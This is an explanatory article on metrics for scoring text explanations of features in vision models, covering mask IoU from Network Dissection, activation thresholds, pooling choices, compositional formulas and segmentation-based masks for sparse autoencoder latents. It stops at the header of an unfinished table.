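# Metrics for scoring explanations of features in vision models: mask IoU, AUROC, CLIP similarity and simulated activations

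## Features, activation maps and the explanations to be scored

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes long lists of numbers from it, layer by layer. The last layers turn these numbers into an output such as a class label or a caption. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the individual numbers represent. One may be high whenever the image shows train tracks, another whenever the background is blurred. A large model has many thousands of these numbers, too many for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers now have other models write a short text, called an explanation, about each one. An explanation can be wrong or only partly right, and researchers use a range of metrics to score it.

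Some metrics compare the parts of an image where the feature is active with the parts that contain the thing named in the explanation. Others check whether images with that thing activate the feature more than images without it, or measure how close text and images are in the embedding space of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Still others have a model predict the activations from the explanation alone, or generate new pictures from the explanation and measure how strongly they activate the feature. All of these metrics start from the same few inputs.

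### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is any scalar inside a network that one can measure for an image or part of an image. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call this a "unit" and include single neurons, channels of a convolutional network, weighted combinations of neurons, and the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Neurons are the obvious units to start with, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common account, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

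A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the vector z of a layer's activations at one position in the image, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and sets all but the k largest results to zero. From the k numbers that remain it rebuilds z as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, and training reduces the error of the reconstruction. This is the TopK variant, which Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, write as:

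f(z) = TopK(z·W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(z) = f(z)·W_dec + b_dec

Each entry of f(z) is the activation of one latent, and the matching row of W_dec is that latent's direction. Ferrando and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents. Zhang and colleagues set k to 256 and used 131,072 latents, after finding that doubling the number of latents did not lower the training loss further.

Each latent is meant to stand for a single concept, but researchers dispute whether it does. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list studies that find SAE latents easier to interpret than neurons and others that find them unstable, and they call the results inconclusive. The metrics work whether or not latents stand for single concepts, because they need only one number per input, which either a neuron or a latent can provide.

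### Activation maps, heatmaps and masks

A vision transformer, the most common type of vision model today, cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. An SAE turns each vector into feature activations, so each feature has one value per patch. These values, arranged on the grid of patches, form the feature's activation map for that image. The grid's resolution varies between models. In the experiments of Ferrando and colleagues, the image encoder of Gemma 3 produces a 64-by-64 grid (4,096 positions) and that of InternVL3 a 16-by-16 grid (256 positions).

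An activation map can be used as a heatmap or a feature mask. A heatmap keeps the continuous values, usually shown as a colour overlay on the picture. A feature mask replaces each value with 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose four patches have activations 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 3.1. A threshold of 0 gives the mask 0, 1, 1, 1, while a threshold of 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 1. Raising the threshold shrinks the region that a metric compares with the explanation from three patches to one, even though the feature is the same.

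The activation map shows where the feature is active, which may not be where the evidence for it lies. Self-attention, which passes information between patches in a transformer, can carry a signal across the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature for "despair" that activated most strongly on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back to the input pixels and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They also sorted the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP model by hand. Such displaced features were rare in the early layers and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%, though they acknowledge that this sorting is subjective. Even a correct explanation of a displaced feature would score badly on any metric that compares locations.

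Many procedures need one number per image rather than a map, so they pool the activations, most often by taking the mean or the maximum over patches. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two images have 16 patches each, and the first has one patch with activation 8 and the rest at 0, while every patch in the second has activation 1. The second image ranks higher by mean (1 against 0.5), but the first ranks higher by maximum (8 against 1). Mean pooling therefore favours things that fill the frame, such as textures and backgrounds, while maximum pooling allows a small object to score as high as a large one. In one paper, Chiaburu and colleagues use the mean to pick each feature's top images and the maximum to get the image-level values that some of their other metrics need.

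### How software writes an explanation

The usual way to explain a feature starts with its top-activating images, the few images in a collection on which its pooled activation is highest. Zhang and colleagues ran 46,684 images through the multimodal model LLaVA-NeXT-8B, averaged each feature's activation over the 576 patch positions in each image, and kept the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out all but the most active patches and asked a much larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, to find what the five images had in common. If it found nothing, it output "unable to produce explanations". Otherwise it produced a sentence such as "The feature activates on the train tracks", which a smaller language model shortened to "Train tracks".

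Other explainers use different inputs. In Chiaburu and colleagues' pipeline, a captioning model describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid laid over the image, and a language model then infers the concept from the captions and activation values, without access to the image. Ferrando and colleagues also tried a method they call steering, which needs no top images. They gave the vision encoder a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's activations at every position, and prompted the attached language model to describe the image.

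Comparing steering with the usual procedure revealed a typical error. For one feature, the top images led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. Birds sit on branches in many photographs, and the explainer had named the most prominent object. Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias and looked for it among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in mask IoU. When the explainer received heatmaps over full images, it named an animal where steering had named a background for more than 40% of these features. When it received images with the inactive patches hidden, the share was 6 to 8%. These features were selected for disagreement and steering was used as the reference, so the percentages are a poor guide to features in general, but they do suggest that explainers are easily misled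 by whatever is visible around the active region.

Heatmaps may still be better than bare images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports early results in which heatmap overlays raised the F1 score of the descriptions by about 0.2. F1 measures how well yes-or-no judgements match the facts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The images used for scoring must differ from those used for explaining. If a feature responds to branches but its top five images all show a bird on a branch, the explanation "bird" fits all five and would score very well on them. The error shows up only on new images, which include branches without birds and birds without branches. To guard against overfitting, Oikarinen and colleagues ask for two disjoint datasets. Ferrando and colleagues score on the ImageNet test set, whose 50,000 images were not used to write the explanations. Chiaburu and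 colleagues explain a feature from five of its ten top images and score on the other five plus five random ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose pipeline is the earliest of these, scored on top-five images from the same collection that supplied the explainer's images, which makes their scores harder to trust.

### Two vectors and a function that compares them

Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 existing evaluation methods for vision and language models and found that nearly all of them compute the score as a function s(a, c) of two vectors. The activation vector a lists the feature's activation on every input in the dataset. The concept vector c lists the degree to which the explanation's concept is present in each of those inputs. Its entries can be zeros and ones or fractions. For example, if seven of ten human raters see train tracks in an image, the entry for that image is 0.7. The score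 is high when the two vectors agree.

Four choices define an evaluation of this kind.

- **The metric**, meaning the function s itself: intersection over union, correlation, area under a curve and so on.
- **The source of the concept vector.** The labels can come from an annotated dataset, from human raters or from a model that guesses them. Another option is to generate images from the explanation and count each of them as containing the concept.
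- **The granularity.** An entry can stand for a whole image or for a single pixel or patch. Consider a feature that is active on the sky above train tracks and nowhere else. Image by image, "train tracks" could describe it perfectly. Pixel by pixel, the two would hardly overlap.
- **The probing dataset**, meaning the images on which a and c are recorded. A collection without railways cannot show whether "train tracks" is right. Oikarinen and colleagues recall an earlier finding about the language model BERT, in which neurons with an apparently clear meaning on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another.

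Two papers can thus report "IoU" for the same feature and have measured quite different things.

Some studies instead compare the explanation with a reference description written by people, without checking it against the feature's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this unreliable because it assumes that every feature has a single correct description, which a polysemantic neuron or an abstract graphical pattern may not have.

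### Recall, precision and the "pet" feature

Several metrics first reduce both vectors to zeros and ones. An input then either activates the feature strongly or does not, and either contains the concept or does not. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, which gives four cases:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
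| Feature inactive | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of concept-containing inputs that strongly activate the feature. Intersection over union (IoU) is TP / (TP + FP + FN), so false positives and false negatives both lower it.

The meanings of recall and precision can differ between papers. One can equally well treat the concept as the truth and the feature as a detector for it, which swaps false positives with false negatives and recall with precision. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues uses "precision" for what they themselves call recall. IoU is the same under either convention.

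Their worked example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical feature is active on the first three and silent on the rest, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the correct explanation is "pet". Four candidate explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
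| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because every image that activates the feature shows an animal, and recall does not count the three animals that fail to activate it. Precision gives "dog" a perfect score because both dogs activate the feature, and precision does not count the cat that also activates it. Of the three metrics, only IoU ranks "pet" above every other explanation.

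Both errors occur with real features. Like "dog", "cat faces" is too specific as an explanation of the Inception neuron that also responds to car fronts. Like "animal", "bird" is too generic for a feature that responds only to birds in flight. The generic error is more worrying in practice because a very common check, showing people a feature's top images and asking whether the explanation fits them, measures only recall. This check is popular partly because nobody has to label the images to which the feature doesn't respond. Oikarinen and colleagues later turn the two errors into formal tests of 18 metrics.

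### What makes a feature fire, and what the feature does

An image determines how active a feature is, and the feature's activity influences later layers and the output. Oikarinen and colleagues call an explanation input-based if it describes what activates the feature and output-based if it describes the effects of that activation. The metrics for vision features described above evaluate input-based explanations.

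The inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output can suggest different descriptions. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, discuss a language-model feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model produced more words related to war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. They also tested thousands of features in several language models. Descriptions written from top-activating inputs were usually better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, while descriptions written from a feature's effect on the output were better at predicting what the model would write when the feature was amplified, and the gaps were often wide.

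Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set SAE features in CLIP to high values and recorded how the model's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of possible labels. At the threshold they chose, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they examined in one late layer had a concentrated effect on the output. Others spread their effect over hundreds of labels or had hardly any. Some of these may matter only in combination with other features, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for, so the count does not prove that the model doesn't use them. An input-based score does not measure a feature's effect on the output. A high score for "train tracks" is evidence that tracks activate the feature, but not that the model uses the feature when it labels the picture a railway station.

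## Mask IoU with human-labelled regions, and the choice of activation threshold

Mask IoU scores an explanation by how closely the region where a feature is active matches the region that shows the concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows in *Network Dissection*. They applied it to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and produce one activation map per channel for each image.

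### Network Dissection step by step

The procedure requires images in which the location of each concept is marked. Bau and colleagues merged five labelled collections into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. A pixel can have several labels; for example, one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the full image.

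For a feature k, the computation runs as follows.

1. Run every image through the network and record the feature's activation map.
2. Collect the activations from all positions in all images and find the value T_k that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each feature gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between measured positions with weighted averages of the nearest values.
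4. Set every pixel at or above T_k to 1 and all others to 0. This gives the feature mask M_k(x) for image x.
5. For each concept c with concept mask L_c(x), add up the intersections over the images, add up the unions, and divide:

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c, because the original collections did not all label the same categories. Otherwise, an image that nobody had checked for textures would count as having none.

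The concept with the highest IoU becomes the feature's explanation, and that IoU is also the explanation's score. The score is slightly too high on average because it is the largest of 1,197, all computed on the same images used to choose the explanation. The bias is greatest for rare concepts (a label needs only ten images to be included in Broden). IoU can also score an explanation from another source, as long as the dataset has masks for the concept.

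Bau and colleagues call a feature a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. To compare networks, they count how many different concepts a layer has detectors for. They report that other cut-offs change the counts but leave the order of the networks stable. That supports using 0.04 to rank networks, but it doesn't show that a particular feature with an IoU of 0.05 has the right label.

They also had people check the labels. Paid raters saw 15 images per neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The neurons came from AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of phrases written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The test covered only neurons that people had already been able to describe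 (194 of 256 in the last layer), and it measured only recall because raters saw only highly activating images. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), adds that the labels fit worst in the lower layers and for textures. For example, raters called one neuron a "windows" detector, while the procedure had chosen the texture "chequered".

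Another experiment is better evidence that the score measures something real. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which preserves the layer's information but makes each new channel a mixture of the original ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If an IoU above 0.04 were easy to get by accident, the mixtures would have detected about as many concepts as the original neurons.

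The method can find only concepts that its dataset labels, so a neuron that responds perfectly to a concept missing from Broden gets a low score, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The need for masks also limits where researchers can use it. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating explanations with generated images, describes the approach as primarily applicable to convolutional neurons, but the formula can also be applied to vision transformers, whose patch grids can be enlarged in the same way.

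### Why the scores are low

An IoU of 0.04 looks like a failure to anyone used to image segmentation, where good models score far higher. Much of the gap comes from the threshold. Suppose the feature mask covers a share p of all pixels and the concept a share q. The intersection can be no larger than the smaller of the two, and the union no smaller than the larger, so

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

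Network Dissection sets p, the share of pixels in the feature mask, at about 0.5% for every feature. If the concept covers a share q = 5% of the pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/5 = 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. A feature unrelated to the concept would be expected to overlap it on a share p × q of the pixels, which gives an IoU of about 0.005. For the IoU to reach 0.04, about 42% of the feature mask must lie on the concept.

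| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | IoU if unrelated | Share of active pixels on the concept at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | out of reach |

The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore about nine times the chance level for a concept with a 5% share, and a feature has to be fairly selective to pass it. The cut-off is lenient for a concept with a 0.5% share, because a feature can pass with 92% of its active pixels outside the concept. Above a share of 12.5%, no feature can pass. A neuron that responded only to sky would fail in a dataset of landscapes, because the procedure discards most of its activations.

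So an IoU means little unless one knows the size of the concept. One remedy is to correct for chance by subtracting the overlap expected from a random mask of the same size. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes this variant, which comes from earlier work by Harth and was meant to stop whole-scene labels from scoring highest through thin, scattered overlap. Another option is to divide each IoU by the highest value possible for masks of those sizes, but then a tiny feature mask inside a huge concept scores 1, which again favours generic explanations.

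### One image at six thresholds

A single image with a 4-by-4 grid of patches can illustrate the effect of the threshold. The concept "train" covers four patches, where the feature's activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the other twelve patches, one has activation 0.5, one has 0.2 and ten have zero.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting IoU together with five other measures, two of which are pixel-level precision and recall. The precision, called detection accuracy, is the share of the concept's pixels on which the feature is active. The recall, called activation coverage, is the share of the feature's active pixels that lie on the concept.

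| Threshold | Active patches | Of these, on the train | IoU | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| any value above 0 | 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

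The IoU ranges from 0.25 to 0.67 for the same feature, image and explanation. It both rises and falls as the threshold is lowered, because each step adds a patch that may or may not belong to the train. The other two columns show which kind of error reduces the score. At a threshold of 0.85, the IoU is low only because the feature mask misses most of the train. At 0.15, the mask covers most of the train but also two patches outside it.

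The threshold can also change which explanation scores highest. Suppose the dataset has a second label, "wheel", for the two patches with activations 0.9 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.6, "wheel" scores 2/2 = 1 and "train" scores 0.50. If every value above zero counts, "wheel" falls to 2/6 = 0.33 and "train" rises to 0.67. Lower thresholds therefore favour concepts that cover larger regions.

La Rosa and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in real neurons. They explained 100 neurons using the top 0.5% of activations, then widened the range in steps up to the top 50%. As the range grew, more of the winning labels were colours and fewer were objects. They argue that mask size cannot explain this, since colour regions and object regions have similar average areas, and conclude that neurons respond to different concepts at different activation levels. However, part of the shift may still be an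 effect of size, because pooled IoU depends on how much of the whole dataset a concept covers. In Broden, the average colour label occurs in 59,250 images, while the average object label occurs in 491.

A fixed percentage causes a different problem with sparse autoencoders. In the SAE that Zhang and colleagues trained, at most 256 of the 131,072 latents are active at any position, so the average latent is active at no more than 0.2% of positions. The top 0.5% of its values therefore includes zeros, so the threshold is zero and the rule "at or above the threshold" would mark every pixel as active. Counting only values above zero avoids this. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used that rule for a text model whose activations are never negative, but kept the top 0.5% for images.

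Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one percentage that works well for all neurons. They tuned it on 5% of the neurons in each setting and computed results on the other 95%. Tuning on separate neurons prevents a researcher from picking the threshold that makes each feature's explanation look best. Replacing IoU with F1 would not help, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank explanations in the same order. AUROC needs no activation threshold when the concept serves as the ground truth.

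### Pooled and averaged scores, and the size of a patch

Network Dissection pools its counts by adding up the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing. One could also compute an IoU for each image and take the mean. Suppose the feature mask and the concept mask together cover 100 pixels in one image and overlap on 90 of them, while in another image they cover 10 pixels and overlap on 1. The pooled IoU is 91/110 = 0.83, but the mean of 0.90 and 0.10 is 0.50.

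Pooling pixels across images before computing IoU gives large regions more weight, so a feature that finds trains in close-up but misses them in the distance still scores well. Averaging per-image IoUs weights every image equally, which is fairer to small objects but makes the score more sensitive to small errors. One stray active patch in an image without trains gives that image an IoU of 0, the same as missing a train entirely. Images with neither trains nor activation give 0/0, so evaluators must either exclude them or count them as successes. A pooled score from one paper is therefore not comparable with an averaged score from another.

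The resolution of the activation map also limits the IoU. On a 16-by-16 grid, each patch covers 1/256 of the image, or about 0.39%. If a distant bird covers 0.1% of the image and the feature's mask is one whole patch, the IoU is at most 0.1/0.39 = 0.26, however precisely the feature responds to birds. On a 64-by-64 grid, each patch covers about 0.024%, so about four patches could cover the bird closely. Differences in IoU between models with different grids may therefore partly reflect resolution, especially for small objects.

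Bilinear interpolation changes the size of the active region but does not restore the lost detail. If a single active position is surrounded by zeros, its value after enlargement falls off gradually towards its neighbours. The region above half the peak value covers about 0.6 of a patch, and the region above a quarter of the peak covers about 1.6 patches. Both regions are rounded blobs, whatever the shape of the bird.

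The masks also depend on whether the threshold is computed before or after the activation maps are enlarged. Bau and colleagues computed the 0.5% threshold from the original coarse maps and then enlarged them, whereas Mu and Andreas enlarged the maps first. Only Mu and Andreas's order guarantees that the masks cover 0.5% of the pixels. Interpolation flattens isolated peaks, so with Bau and colleagues' order, the masks for a feature with small, scattered activations can cover less than that.

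### Logical formulas in place of single labels

A single label from a fixed list often describes a feature poorly. Mu and Andreas still scored explanations by IoU, but searched over combinations of labels joined by AND, OR and NOT. The mask of "water OR river" is the union of the two masks, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue pixels from it. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used beam search. It starts from the ten best single labels, extends each with every other label, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the combinations reach a maximum length.

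"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tests logical formulas of concepts as labels for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single labels and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron's single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, for which the dataset has no label.

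Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts. Some of the meaningful formulas look absurd at first, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which describes vertical rails, a concept without its own label. This formula has a decent IoU, but a reader would not guess from the words alone what the neuron responds to.

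The rise in IoU is weaker evidence than it appears, because a longer maximum length gives the search more formulas from which to pick the one with the highest IoU. The score goes up even if the extra terms fit accidents of the dataset. La Rosa and colleagues make this objection and limit their formulas to three concepts. A higher IoU also doesn't show that a feature helps the model. In the scene classifier, Mu and Andreas found that the model was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated high-IoU neurons (a correlation of 0.31). In the text model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the neurons that simple formulas described best encoded crude shortcuts.

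Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that provably finds it and compared the two on Broden, using the usual top 0.5% of activations. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in the deeper DenseNet-161. The scores hardly differed, with a mean IoU of 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the optimum among the ResNet-18 neurons whose formulas differed.

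Quite different explanations can have similar or even identical IoU. For one neuron, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first implies that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas produce identical masks and no overlap score could distinguish them.

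### Scoring several ranges of activation

All the image results so far use only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues split each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges using K-means clustering, which groups similar values, and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. The feature mask for a range marks the pixels whose activation falls within that range. Range 1 holds the lowest activations and range 5 the highest. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18, with the two older methods for comparison. The last column shows how often, in a sample of 128 neurons, the search returned a formula that it also returns for random activations.

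| Activations scored | IoU | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage | Default formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, single label | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | – |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | – |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0% |

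The lowest range has by far the highest IoU but the least informative explanations. Its formulas are mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got formulas of this kind in every range, so they call such formulas default labels and the ranges that receive them "unspecialised". Chance alone could produce the scores in that row. If a range covers 34% of all pixels, a formula covers 54%, and the two are unrelated, then detection accuracy is 0.34, activation coverage is 0.54 and the IoU is 0.26. Averaging IoU over all five ranges (0.15 here) therefore makes the method look better than it is.

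*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports the same decline across all 512 neurons of a ResNet-18. With human-labelled masks, the IoU fell from 0.219 in the lowest activation range to 0.070 in the highest. Masks from a segmentation model gave similar numbers.

Unspecialised activations are not always the lowest ones. ResNet-18 sets negative activations to zero before the search, so its lowest range lies next to zero. In a DenseNet-161 layer that keeps negative values, the third range is the one around zero, and 95% of the formulas for that range were default labels, compared with 5% in each of the two outer ranges. A threshold that keeps only the highest values would miss whatever causes strongly negative activations.

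La Rosa and colleagues describe a pattern they call progressive specialisation in the activations between the default labels and the peak. Lower activations correspond to general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones to more specific objects. In the image, the lower activations often surround the object that produces the higher ones. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. They checked 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts across the five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found in the top 0.5% of activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and default labels in the low ranges could easily look like unrelated concepts.

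The lower activations also affect the model's output. When La Rosa and colleagues masked one range at a time, the network's prediction changed in 9.7% of cases for range 1 and in 11.6% to 13.8% for each of the other four. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. Because the ranges contain different numbers of activations, these rates don't measure how much a single activation matters in each range. But they show that an explanation of the top 0.5%, even one with a high IoU, leaves out activity that affects the network's predictions.

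## Mask IoU with regions drawn by a segmentation model

Network Dissection relies on human outlines, so it cannot score a free-text phrase that no labelled dataset contains, such as "the letters on the shipping containers". In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the human outlines with ones drawn by a segmentation model, a network that divides an image into labelled regions. This saved labour, but the model could still outline only the concepts in its training data.

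Newer segmentation models accept any phrase and return the region that matches it. Zhang and colleagues were among the first to use such a model to score explanations of SAE features. Ferrando and colleagues later adopted the approach. They treat the mask as a simulation of where the feature would be active if the explanation were true.

### From a sentence to a score

Zhang and colleagues compute the score from an explanation and the feature's top five images.

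1. A small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, shortens the explanation to a phrase such as "train tracks".
2. GroundingDINO, an object detector that takes text as input, draws a box around everything in the image that matches the phrase.
3. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) turns each box into a precise outline.
4. The union of the outlined regions is the concept mask.
5. A threshold turns the activation map into a feature mask, and the IoU of the two masks is the score for that image.
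6. The mean over the five images is the score of the explanation.

LLaVA-NeXT's 576 patch positions form a 24-by-24 grid. Suppose the feature is active on 40 patches along the rails, the mask for "train tracks" covers 50 patches, and the two share 35. The IoU is 35 / (40 + 50 − 35) = 0.64. If the other four images give 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, the explanation's score is the mean of the five, 0.31.

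Ferrando and colleagues use SAM 2, a later version of SAM, and count every patch with an activation above zero as active.

The shortening step can change what is scored. In one example from the prompt that Zhang and colleagues gave the small model, a description of a neuron that responds to "Honda vehicles or the Honda logo" is shortened to "Honda vehicles". If the neuron actually responds to the logo, the segmenter outlines whole cars instead. When the logo covers one patch of a 100-patch car, the IoU cannot exceed 0.01, even though the original description mentioned the logo.

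### The study of 5,000 LLaVA features

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to 5,000 features of their SAE, which they had trained on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A language model sorted the explanations into Network Dissection's six concept types. For comparison, the researchers replaced each feature's top five images with five random ones. They also computed a CLIP score, here 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the explanation and of the images. Human experts judged whether a sample of explanations fitted the highlighted regions.

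| Type of concept | IoU | IoU, random images | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.007 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.005 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 85% |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.007 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 0.01 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.007 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 60% |
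| All | 0.20 | 0.005 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 75% |

The average IoU is 40 times the random value, but the random baseline is easy to beat. The SAE is so sparse that most features are inactive on a random image, which makes the IoU zero regardless of the explanation. The comparison shows that features and their explanations coincide far more often in the top images than in arbitrary ones, but not that a feature's own explanation beats a wrong one. A harder test would keep the top images and swap in another feature's explanation. Ferrando and colleagues ran a control of this kind for their steering method, using explanations from randomly chosen other features, and found substantially lower scores on all their metrics, including IoU.

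Colour explanations scored worst. Their IoU was half the average, and their CLIP score was only 0.7 points above that of random images, compared with 5.4 points for all explanations. This may be partly because almost any photograph contains the common colours, which would also explain why random images get their highest CLIP score for this type. The experts also rejected many colour explanations, so the low scores may partly reflect real errors in the explanations.

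Explanations that name materials rank highest and those that name colours rank lowest, both by IoU and by how often the experts accepted them. The two rankings differ for the types in between. Explanations that name parts have a slightly higher IoU than those that name objects (0.21 against 0.19), yet the experts accepted far fewer of them. These differences are only suggestive because there were only about ten explanations per type.

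The experts judged 60 explanations, with two experts assessing each one, and accepted 75%. GPT-4o judged 600 and accepted 89%. These acceptance rates do not measure how often GPT-4o and the experts agreed. With 60 cases, the sampling error on the experts' rate is about 11 percentage points either way, so GPT-4o was probably more lenient, but by an uncertain margin. The gap was widest for colours, where GPT-4o accepted 92% and the experts 60%. Both judged only highlighted regions, so their verdicts measure recall, like those of the raters in Network Dissection.

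Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on three layers with k = 4,096 instead of 256 and scored 100 features. The IoU was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. They take the rise as a sign that deeper layers are easier to interpret. But the IoU at layer 25 is about 50% higher than in the main study, which used the same layer of the same model. With a larger k, more latents are active at each position and a typical feature can cover more patches. This may raise the IoU even if the explanations are no better, so IoUs from SAEs with different sparsity are hard to compare.

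Mask IoU also requires activations that correspond to locations in the image. Those of Qwen-2.5-VL, another multimodal model, do, and its features reached an average IoU of 0.27. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors that do not form a grid of patches, so Zhang and colleagues could compute only the CLIP score for it.

### Three causes of a low score

An explanation may score badly because it is wrong. It may also be right, but phrased in a way that the segmenter cannot match to the correct region. Or it may name something that has no region of its own, such as a mood. Here are some possible outcomes for the feature that is active on 40 patches along the rails:

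| Explanation | Region the segmenter marks | Patches marked | Shared patches | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
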